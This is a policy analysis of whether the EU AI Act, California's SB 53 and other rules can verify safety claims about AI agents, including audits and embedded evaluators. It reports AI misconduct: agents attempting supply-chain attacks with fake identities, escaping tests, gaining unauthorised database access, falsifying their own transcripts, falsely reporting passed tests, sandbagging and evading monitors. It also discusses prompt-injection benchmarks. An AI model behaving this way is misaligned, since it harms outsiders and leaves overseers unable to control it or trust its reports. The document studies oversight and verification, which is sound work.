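Some of Article 14's requirements are much harder to check than others. Anyone can test a stop button by pressing it halfway through a task and checking that the agent halts safely. The article also requires the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. To test this, an auditor could plant 20 errors among 200 loan decisions and count how many the overseers catch. If they caught 18, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68–99%. The check is repeatable, but it covers only errors the auditor knew how to plant.

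Agents make this kind of oversight harder because they act much more often than people check them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) as particular problems for agents that need human approval. A test of 200 decisions on a quiet morning could therefore overstate how many errors the same people would catch after months of approving nearly everything.

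**Article 15** comes closest to requiring what testing can supply. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics it used, and an outsider with suitable data can repeat the measurement. In credit decisions, however, the bank only finds out whether approved applicants repay their loans. It can't directly measure how many of its refusals were wrong, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

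The robustness requirement is less definite, because Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and sets no pass mark. An obvious test for agents is whether hostile text in a document can redirect them. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,054 such attacks, about a quarter of which succeeded against one agent based on GPT-4, now an old model. If an agent resisted all 1,054, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate of attacks of the same kind, but an attacker who studied the agent first could use other kinds.

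**Article 86** gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The explanation doesn't have to describe the model's internals, which makes it easier to verify. If a bank says it refused a loan because of the applicant's existing debts, an auditor can lower the debts in the application, run it again, and see whether the answer changes. This works only if the bank still has the system that made the decision. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but the right concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

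### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. An outsider can confirm that a provider ran its evaluations, but standardised protocols are harder to find. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test has produced very different attack rates for the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

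Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't name weights or activations, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. Before the Commission had these powers, it had to negotiate for access, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that talks were under way with OpenAI, while cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult.

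The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, to help the AI Office, which enforces these rules. Abate's research includes the verification of AI systems. Even with legal access to a model, if the AI Office searched the model's activations for a hidden objective and found nothing, it would have no detection rate to report, for the reasons that auditing games revealed.

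### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess certain risks, including loss of control, defined as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists tendencies that could contribute to such risks, including misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI models.

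| Subject | What the provider must show | Evidence the Code accepts | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The risk is acceptable under criteria the provider has set and justified | A safety report to the AI Office | Whether the provider applied its criteria, but not the size of the risk |
| Tendencies | The provider has considered them as possible sources of risk | Risk scenarios and evaluations | Presence, or a rate under stated test conditions |
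| External evaluation | Qualified outsiders have evaluated the model, unless an exception applies | Their results, or grounds for the exception | Who tested the model, with what access and for how long |
| Responsibility | Named roles have authority and resources to manage risk | The provider's safety framework and internal records | Nearly all of it |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An auditor can check budgets, reporting lines and access to computing power without knowing anything about the model's internals. These checks provide useful evidence about the company, but even a well-organised company can have a model whose tendencies nobody understands.

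A provider must use external evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or it looks early enough for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty. The Code also requires providers to give outside evaluators access after release, including to chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That would help with some of the access problems in earlier evaluations, but it doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought is a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

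### From "lawlessness" to an available test

The Code defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the duties the law would impose on a person in a similar position, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. To test for it, an evaluator must first choose a specific behaviour. Sending malicious code to the maintainer of an open-source project is a clear example, since a person who did this without permission would probably break the law in most countries.

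The AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain challenges already test for this behaviour. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack in 60% of runs, which shows that the tendency exists under those conditions.

Claude Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 100 scenarios, which supports a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the rate of attempts in new scenarios of the same kind. That limit would be too low if the model behaved better because it recognised the test. The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose, but no one can yet certify that they have succeeded.

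The evaluator then has to connect the result to the Code's wording. Adding one line about what was in scope sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks, and the definition doesn't indicate which version of the test better represents "reasonable regard". The test also doesn't cover other forms of lawlessness, such as misusing personal data or ignoring a contract. A provider could honestly report the attack rate for a stated model, set of tools and version of the test, but not that the model lacks a tendency toward lawlessness.

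### Late standards and unfinished guidance

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider has to choose its own tests for requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy and persuade the authorities that those tests are good enough.

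The Omnibus cites the delay in these standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission must request further standards "without undue delay" for products that also come under other EU laws. According to Legal 500, as of 20 November 2026 the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems are high-risk, although consultation on the draft had closed in July. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, to issue guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale.

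There is even less on agents specifically. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, agents are mentioned in the final guidelines on a different part of the Act, which requires systems to disclose that they are AI. The Commission has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future work.

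### Assessing a system that keeps changing

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This suits a medical scanner that its manufacturer updates once a year, but an agent can change when the supplier updates its underlying model, when someone connects a new tool, or when the agent adds to its own memory.

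The provider has to test the changed system to know whether a change affects compliance, and that testing is much of the work of a new assessment. Han's credit experiment showed that a routine model update can reverse a decision by moving a score only slightly. A provider could plausibly call such an update minor because its average effect is small, although an applicant whose decision was reversed would disagree.

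The Act partly allows for this. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could set limits in advance, such as a list of permitted tools and a minimum accuracy, and retest the agent after each update. This works for properties that the provider can measure, but not for a tendency that appears only with an unusual combination of memory, tools and instructions.

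An outside body that carries out the assessment must be a notified body, meaning one that a national authority has approved for the purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new list of the technologies for which such bodies can seek approval, which includes "Agentic AI" under "Emerging AI technologies". The EU has therefore created a way to authorise assessors of agents, but it does not yet have a standard method for them to use.

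### Chains with no single provider

If a software company builds the loan agent on OpenAI's model and sells it to a bank, the software company is the provider of the high-risk system, even though it can't inspect the model's weights. Under the amended Article 25, it must have a written agreement with OpenAI that specifies the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The requirement is an improvement for auditors, although the agreement can only provide access to evidence that exists.

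If the bank instead turns a general office agent into a loan agent, the bank becomes the provider. The agent's original supplier must then tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that its product must not become a high-risk system. A supplier might also use such a sentence to keep a system out of the high-risk category, but draft Commission guidelines would not allow this if its marketing promotes high-risk uses.

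Contracts no longer work when an agent finds the tools and other agents it works with while it is running. The bank's agent might call a tool it has never used before, or negotiate with an applicant's personal agent. Each component may have a provider, but no company has put the combination on the market, so it is unclear who would have to assess it. In an international consensus report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe multi-agent systems and agent supply chains as areas of ongoing research, and conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability, security and trustworthiness.

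Supervision is also divided, between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company makes both the agent and its model, while national authorities supervise most others. In the loan example, the AI Office would oversee OpenAI's model and a national authority would oversee the software company's agent. To find out why the agent refused a loan, the two regulators might have to combine evidence that neither could obtain alone. The Hugging Face attack was simpler in this respect, because OpenAI had launched all the agents and held most of the records.

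### Reasonable measures instead of proof

A defender of the Act can reply that it never requires proof that a model is harmless. Systems must be "sufficiently" transparent and "appropriately" accurate, people must be able to oversee them "as appropriate and proportionate", and evaluations must reflect the state of the art. Law often works this way. For example, a factory owner has to take sensible precautions against fire but doesn't have to prove that the factory can't burn.

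The Omnibus supports this reading. Its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent can apply to a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard is demanding, but it can be tested by trying to generate the images and counting the successes.

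The reply is persuasive as an account of companies' legal obligations. But a provider can comply with Article 55 even though nobody can verify claim 6, that an agent has no hidden objective, so compliance is weak evidence for that claim. A bank that buys a compliant agent can conclude that the provider has followed an accepted process, but not that anyone has checked what the model's computation steers towards.

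A duty tied to the state of the art also protects less if the available evidence gets worse. OpenAI found that monitors that read only the chain of thought generally did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues say that behaviour that undermines human control now poses a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A provider could use the best available monitor two years in a row and comply both times, even if a clean result was weaker evidence in the second year. Regulators would notice the decline only if providers also had to report how often their monitors miss known cases of misbehaviour.

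### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It followed up on 6 November with questions about the summer's incidents.

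ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on why the Commission questioned the two companies. Both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

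The Commission can check some of the answers. For the July attack, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which the Commission could compare with OpenAI's transcripts. A total count of incidents is harder to check because it is only as reliable as the search that produced it. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents. To test the search, the Commission could ask Anthropic to plant known incidents among the runs and report how many the search finds.

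The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so its application to these incidents is disputed. Some legal experts think the exemption covers agents that escaped during tests, but a Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

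If those legal experts are right, the Act will do little about agents that cause harm before release, when developers often test them with some safeguards switched off. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though it may wait until January. It has not found a breach so far. Civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties now rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims such as those about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

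## What other laws ask and how large the shortfall is

California's main AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies on companies' own declarations even more than the EU's AI Act does.

### What SB 53 requires

The Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers.

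Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

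| Duty | Who has it | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | That the framework exists, but only partly whether the company follows it |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All developers | Basic facts such as the release date |
| Summarise risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | The evaluators' part, if they confirm it |
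| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Almost nothing, because the summaries are confidential |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All developers | Only incidents that someone else also noticed |

The Act requires a developer to describe its approach, carry it out and disclose the results, but not to show that its model is safe. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company searches carefully for hidden objectives, finds none, and announces that its model has none. If the model does have one, the announcement is false but probably lawful. The Act holds companies responsible for their honesty and care, which a court can judge without knowing the model's actual objectives.

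Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### When a model deceives its developer

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of them involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is deception by a model, and it is the only one that clearly applies when nobody is hurt and the damage is limited. An event like the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have to qualify as deception for the Act to require a report. The deception clause has four conditions:

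- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first condition excludes deception of anyone else, such as the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure with fake identities. The second condition concerns purpose, and the Act does not specify what evidence would establish it.

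Suppose the coding agent reports that all tests passed, but a reliable log shows that three failed. The agent may have misread the results or lost them when it summarised its history. Investigators can begin by checking whether the failures were in the text the model received just before it wrote the report. If the failures were missing, an error is the more likely explanation.

If the failures were there, the investigators can look at other false reports. Suppose they find 20, all overstating the agent's success. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Random error would then be a poor explanation, but deception wouldn't be the only alternative. Training that rewards apparent success could also give a model a habit of reporting optimistically, whoever reads the report.

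An experiment can help separate these explanations. The investigators rerun the task 100 times after telling the agent that a failed test will send its work to a human reviewer, and 100 times after telling it that a failure has no consequences. If it falsely reports success 30 times in the first group and 5 times in the second, that is good evidence of deception, because the false reports depend on whether a failure would lead to human review. The reruns would be evidence about the original incident, but they would not be reportable incidents themselves because they are designed to elicit deception. An agent that recognised the reruns as tests might behave differently in them, so an equal number of false reports in both groups would not rule out deception.

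A chain of thought that contains a plan to mislead the monitor would strengthen the case considerably. A deception probe would add less, because existing probes often respond to something that accompanies lying rather than to lying itself.

Applying the Act would still take a lot of judgement, for example in the case of the agents in the Hugging Face attack that falsified parts of their own transcripts. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking. But the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the Act gives no method for deciding whether they demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

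The reporting deadline is uncertain too. It is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "discover" among the terms the Act leaves undefined. If a monitor flags a false report on 1 March, an engineer confirms it on 10 March, and the reruns finish on 5 April, the deadline could be 16 March, 25 March or 20 April. Counting from the flag would send the state many false alarms, while counting from the end of the reruns would favour companies that investigate slowly.

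Even a report filed promptly gives the state little basis for reaching its own conclusion. It must give the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach logs or transcripts, so officials would normally learn that a model deceived its developer only if the developer had already concluded that it did.

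### The first year of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assesses where California stands a year after the Act passed. The idea behind the Act is that companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. During that year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to databases.

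The Carnegie report calls the Act a critical first step, but many practical decisions are still open, such as how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. After working on the report, one of its writers joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic. Both employers have a direct interest in how California applies the law.

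The "verify" half is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected soon after the Act passed that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. State officials do review the incident reports they receive, but the Act gives them no express power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. The European Commission can do both.

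Whistleblowers are the Act's most independent source of evidence. The Act protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. These employees could reveal that a company had concealed a bad test result, but they couldn't reveal an AI system's hidden objective if everyone at the company had missed it.

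An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the current law, expects audit requirements to return eventually. In November 2026 Newsom proposed independent testing, standards set by the state and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

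Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrower law on the grounds that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment and let rules develop around demonstrated risks. This argument is persuasive for claim 6, that an agent has no hidden objective, because legislators had no validated test to require, and a mandatory search without a known detection rate would have produced certificates of little value. It is much less persuasive for claims that outsiders can already check, such as that an incident log is complete.

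### Other states and Asia

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same broad approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois law because all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

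States with similar laws could compare what a company tells each of them, and an inconsistency would be a useful warning. But consistency would do little to show that the statements are accurate, because they would all come from the company and probably rest on the same internal tests.

Singapore has a more testable approach in AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that turns general principles into specific tests and a questionnaire. For example, a company can measure whether a model's error rate differs between groups of people, and someone else can repeat the measurement. AI Verify is mostly limited to properties that such tests can measure, so a good result is no evidence about a hidden objective. Singapore's separate document on agents and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 are both guidance, so neither creates a legal duty to prove anything about a model's internals.

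China's binding rules on generative AI instead use what Seth and Sankarapu call "state-embedded" verification, in which state bodies have privileged access granted by law. This could overcome a developer's refusal to give access, but it would not provide a way to find hidden objectives, and independent parties could not repeat the state's checks.

### Comparing 21 laws and codes

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure the shortfall across countries by comparing 21 "instruments", a term that covers laws, standards and voluntary codes. They focused on 17 national and international instruments from 13 jurisdictions. They included the other four for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, AI companies' own safety frameworks, and the vetoed SB 1047.

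For each instrument they estimated two things:

- **A** is the level of access that the instrument's accepted evidence implicitly assumes.
- **V** is the highest level that independent evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements.

V and A use the same scale, which rises from behavioural tests to documents, grey-box access, white-box access and finally state-embedded access. An instrument has a gap if V is lower than A. For example, a law that presumed white-box evidence would have a gap if evaluators could usually only send prompts and read documents.

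| Colour | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can routinely check some claims but not others | 1 (Singapore) |
| Amber | V falls short of A, but controlled access could close the gap | 16 |
| Red | Checking needs access that independent evaluators do not have at scale | 3 (the EU's high-risk rules, SB 53 and SB 1047) |
| None | The UN resolution, which they did not code | 1 |

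No instrument is rated green throughout. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that governments are accepting fragile assurance, meaning evidence that outsiders can't reproduce or that doesn't support the claim.

### Whether the comparison holds up

The colours don't follow from the formula. Eight of the amber instruments accept behavioural evidence alone, which outside evaluators routinely have, so they should be green. SB 53 is red and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is amber, although both are coded as accepting behavioural tests and documents. Seth and Sankarapu explain that SB 53 is red because such evidence can't verify its claims about catastrophic risk. But that changes A from the access assumed by the accepted evidence to the access needed to verify the claim. The second meaning is more useful, but Article 55 also covers risks such as loss of control, so by that standard it should probably be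 red too.

A larger problem is deciding which claims a law requires. SB 53 does not require claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, although Seth and Sankarapu say it does. It requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight, which is a duty to have a process. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains, and say they are measuring whether anyone can verify the underlying claim, not whether the company has obeyed the law. That is reasonable to measure, but the result depends on which underlying claim the reader supplies.

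To test how sensitive their result was, they recoded five disputed amber instruments as green for simple claims, such as limits on bias. Seventeen of the 21 still fell short on at least one kind of claim. This test still assumes that the instruments make claims about hidden properties, and most of the result depends on that assumption. A reader who thinks a law requires only a documented process would find a much smaller shortfall.

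The coding also contains mistakes. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they wrongly say it has no civil penalties. They refer to four red instruments, but their table has three, and they rate the United Arab Emirates' strategy amber without stating its access level. These errors don't undermine their main argument, but the colours are better treated as informed opinions than as measurements.

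The value of V may also be out of date. In early 2026, METR got access to the full chains of thought of internal models at four companies. The coding rule would exclude this as a one-off, but V would rise if such access became routine. The gap for hidden objectives would remain, because V measures what evaluators can see, and even an evaluator who can see every weight and activation has no method of searching for hidden objectives with a known detection rate.

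The idea of fragile assurance is more useful than the colours because it separates two problems that need different remedies. Suppose a developer states in a published summary that tests found no tendency to evade control. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, but the developer could fix that by sharing the model and the test materials. Even then, a clean result would not rule out a tendency that the model conceals during tests.

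Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The score measures how fully a law covers these principles, so a law could score well by requiring things that nobody can check.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an AI system into eight layers and consider how far the rules of different jurisdictions cover each one. The layers start with source data and the model, and also include memory, agent reasoning, tools and actions. They describe this as their own working vocabulary, not an established classification. It helps identify parts of an agent that a law doesn't cover, but whether a law covers a layer is separate from whether anyone can verify what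 happens there. A law may regulate an agent's reasoning, which nobody can reliably check, and leave out its tool permissions, which an engineer can list and test.

None of these comparisons measures the shortfall in a way that allows comparison between countries. Seth and Sankarapu's scale ranks kinds of access, but it doesn't show whether the step from documents to grey-box access is larger or smaller than the step from grey-box to white-box. The shortfall is easier to state claim by claim. For SB 53, it is small on whether a company has published its framework, moderate on whether the company follows it, and very large on whether a model that passed its tests conceals a dangerous tendency.

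### How the gap constrains regulators

Regulators can most easily enforce requirements when they can prove a violation. California's Attorney General could quickly show that a company had failed to publish a framework. To show that the company's conclusions about risk were unreasonable, the Attorney General would need experts who could testify to what better tests would have found. Companies therefore have a stronger legal incentive to make their documents complete than to make them informative.

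The gap also encourages vague rules. Legislators can't set a numerical limit on a tendency that nobody can measure, so they write "materially increased" or "appropriate" and leave the details to developers. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, then penalises it for breaking its own framework. A developer therefore takes much less legal risk by promising to "take appropriate action" than by promising to stop using a model if it evades a monitor in more than 1% of tests, because the second promise gives the state something definite to enforce.

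Measurability also affects which models a law covers. Computing power and revenue are imperfect guides to danger, but someone could check both. SB 53 explicitly mentions external verifiability only where it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can determine which companies and models the Act covers. The Act has no such requirement for the companies' claims that their models are safe.

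US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk of 17 April 2026. Banks can test a conventional credit model by comparing its predictions with later repayments, but they have no similar record for an agent that reads documents, chooses tools and changes whenever its supplier updates it. The exclusion roughly matches the limits of established validation methods, although the regulators may have had other reasons for it. It avoids requiring validation that banks could not carry out, but it also gives them less guidance on the systems they understand least.

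Lawmakers have also responded by delaying requirements. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because technical standards were late. In California, the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing anonymised summaries of incidents until 1 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

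Weak standards of evidence may also spread. Seth and Sankarapu argue that fast deployment, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour behavioural evidence, and that later laws tend to copy the standards of earlier ones. They present this as a pattern, not a proven cause. The laws in New York and Illinois fit the pattern, but Newsom's proposal for independent testing goes against it. Their claim that official safety institutes have retreated is less convincing. They cite the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, but the institute has since run some of the most searching public tests of whether agents sabotage research or attack outsiders.

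Finally, regulators depend on developers to find the incidents they report. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable incidents. One monitors its agents closely and finds 60, while the other finds 5. If both report honestly, the more careful company appears 12 times as dangerous. California's public summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers won't be able to tell whether the total rose because agents behaved worse or because companies searched harder. To interpret the figures, regulators would also need to know what share of planted test incidents each company's monitoring had caught, which SB 53 does not require companies to report.

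## Outside auditors and the access they need

Under SB 53, Californian developers largely check their own claims. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more state laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules on who may audit AI systems and how independent the auditors must be. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

A developer that expects a bad result can therefore decline an audit, so published audits will probably make the industry look better than it is. Rules on independence still help, because they make it harder to buy a favourable opinion. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and introduces annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is a poor way to keep track of agents if Brundage and colleagues are right that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within weeks.

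At the federal level, the only commitment to outside auditing is a voluntary White House accord dated 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by hiring an evaluator to measure its models without asking the evaluator to confirm any particular claim.

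Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to game the tests. This is a fair objection to certificates of safety, but a weaker one to audits of narrower statements, such as how many incidents a company has had.

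### METR's proposal for assessing alignment

METR's proposal of 14 October 2026 would have evaluators first survey the recorded misbehaviour of a company's models, then test whether that record understates the risk.

The second step is needed because a short list of incidents may only reflect weak monitoring, as with California's incident reports. Suppose a company has recorded 60 incidents. Evaluators plant 50 more in its logs, and its monitoring catches 40 of them. If it catches real incidents at the same rate, there were about 75 real incidents in total. If it had caught only 10 of the planted ones, the estimate would be 300. Real incidents may be subtler than the planted ones, in which case even the corrected figure is too low. The method also can't count misbehaviour that would appear only in situations that haven't arisen yet.

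Some of this work has begun. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities. Each could let an incident go unrecorded, though this doesn't show that any incident did.

To do this, evaluators need more than the ability to prompt a model. The Decoder reports that in July METR proposed independent investigations after serious incidents, in which investigators could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that METR's approach includes reading transcripts and interviewing employees. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the main model or study its training.

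Developers hold other records that would help auditors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks flags for misalignment across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a training run. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell whether a misaligned behavior disappeared during training or the monitor merely stopped detecting it.

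### The first embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026, and the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

Six METR employees followed in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News describes three levels of evaluator:

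| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (includes SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit) | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest (only METR so far) | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can ask for limited removals |

OpenAI has promised something similar. By 19 November it had what the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

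Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of inspectors with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. They can't read everything, but they can sample. If they drew 300 incident records at random and found every one accurate, the 3/n rule would put the share of inaccurate records at no more than about 1%. Sampling would not reveal problems that nobody recorded, and METR is there by invitation, without a bank inspector's legal powers.

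### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

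One of Anthropic's criteria for evaluators is independence, meaning they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic in that sense. But a firm that earns money from a joint business with Anthropic has a reason to avoid damaging Anthropic's reputation, however small its fee for the evaluation.

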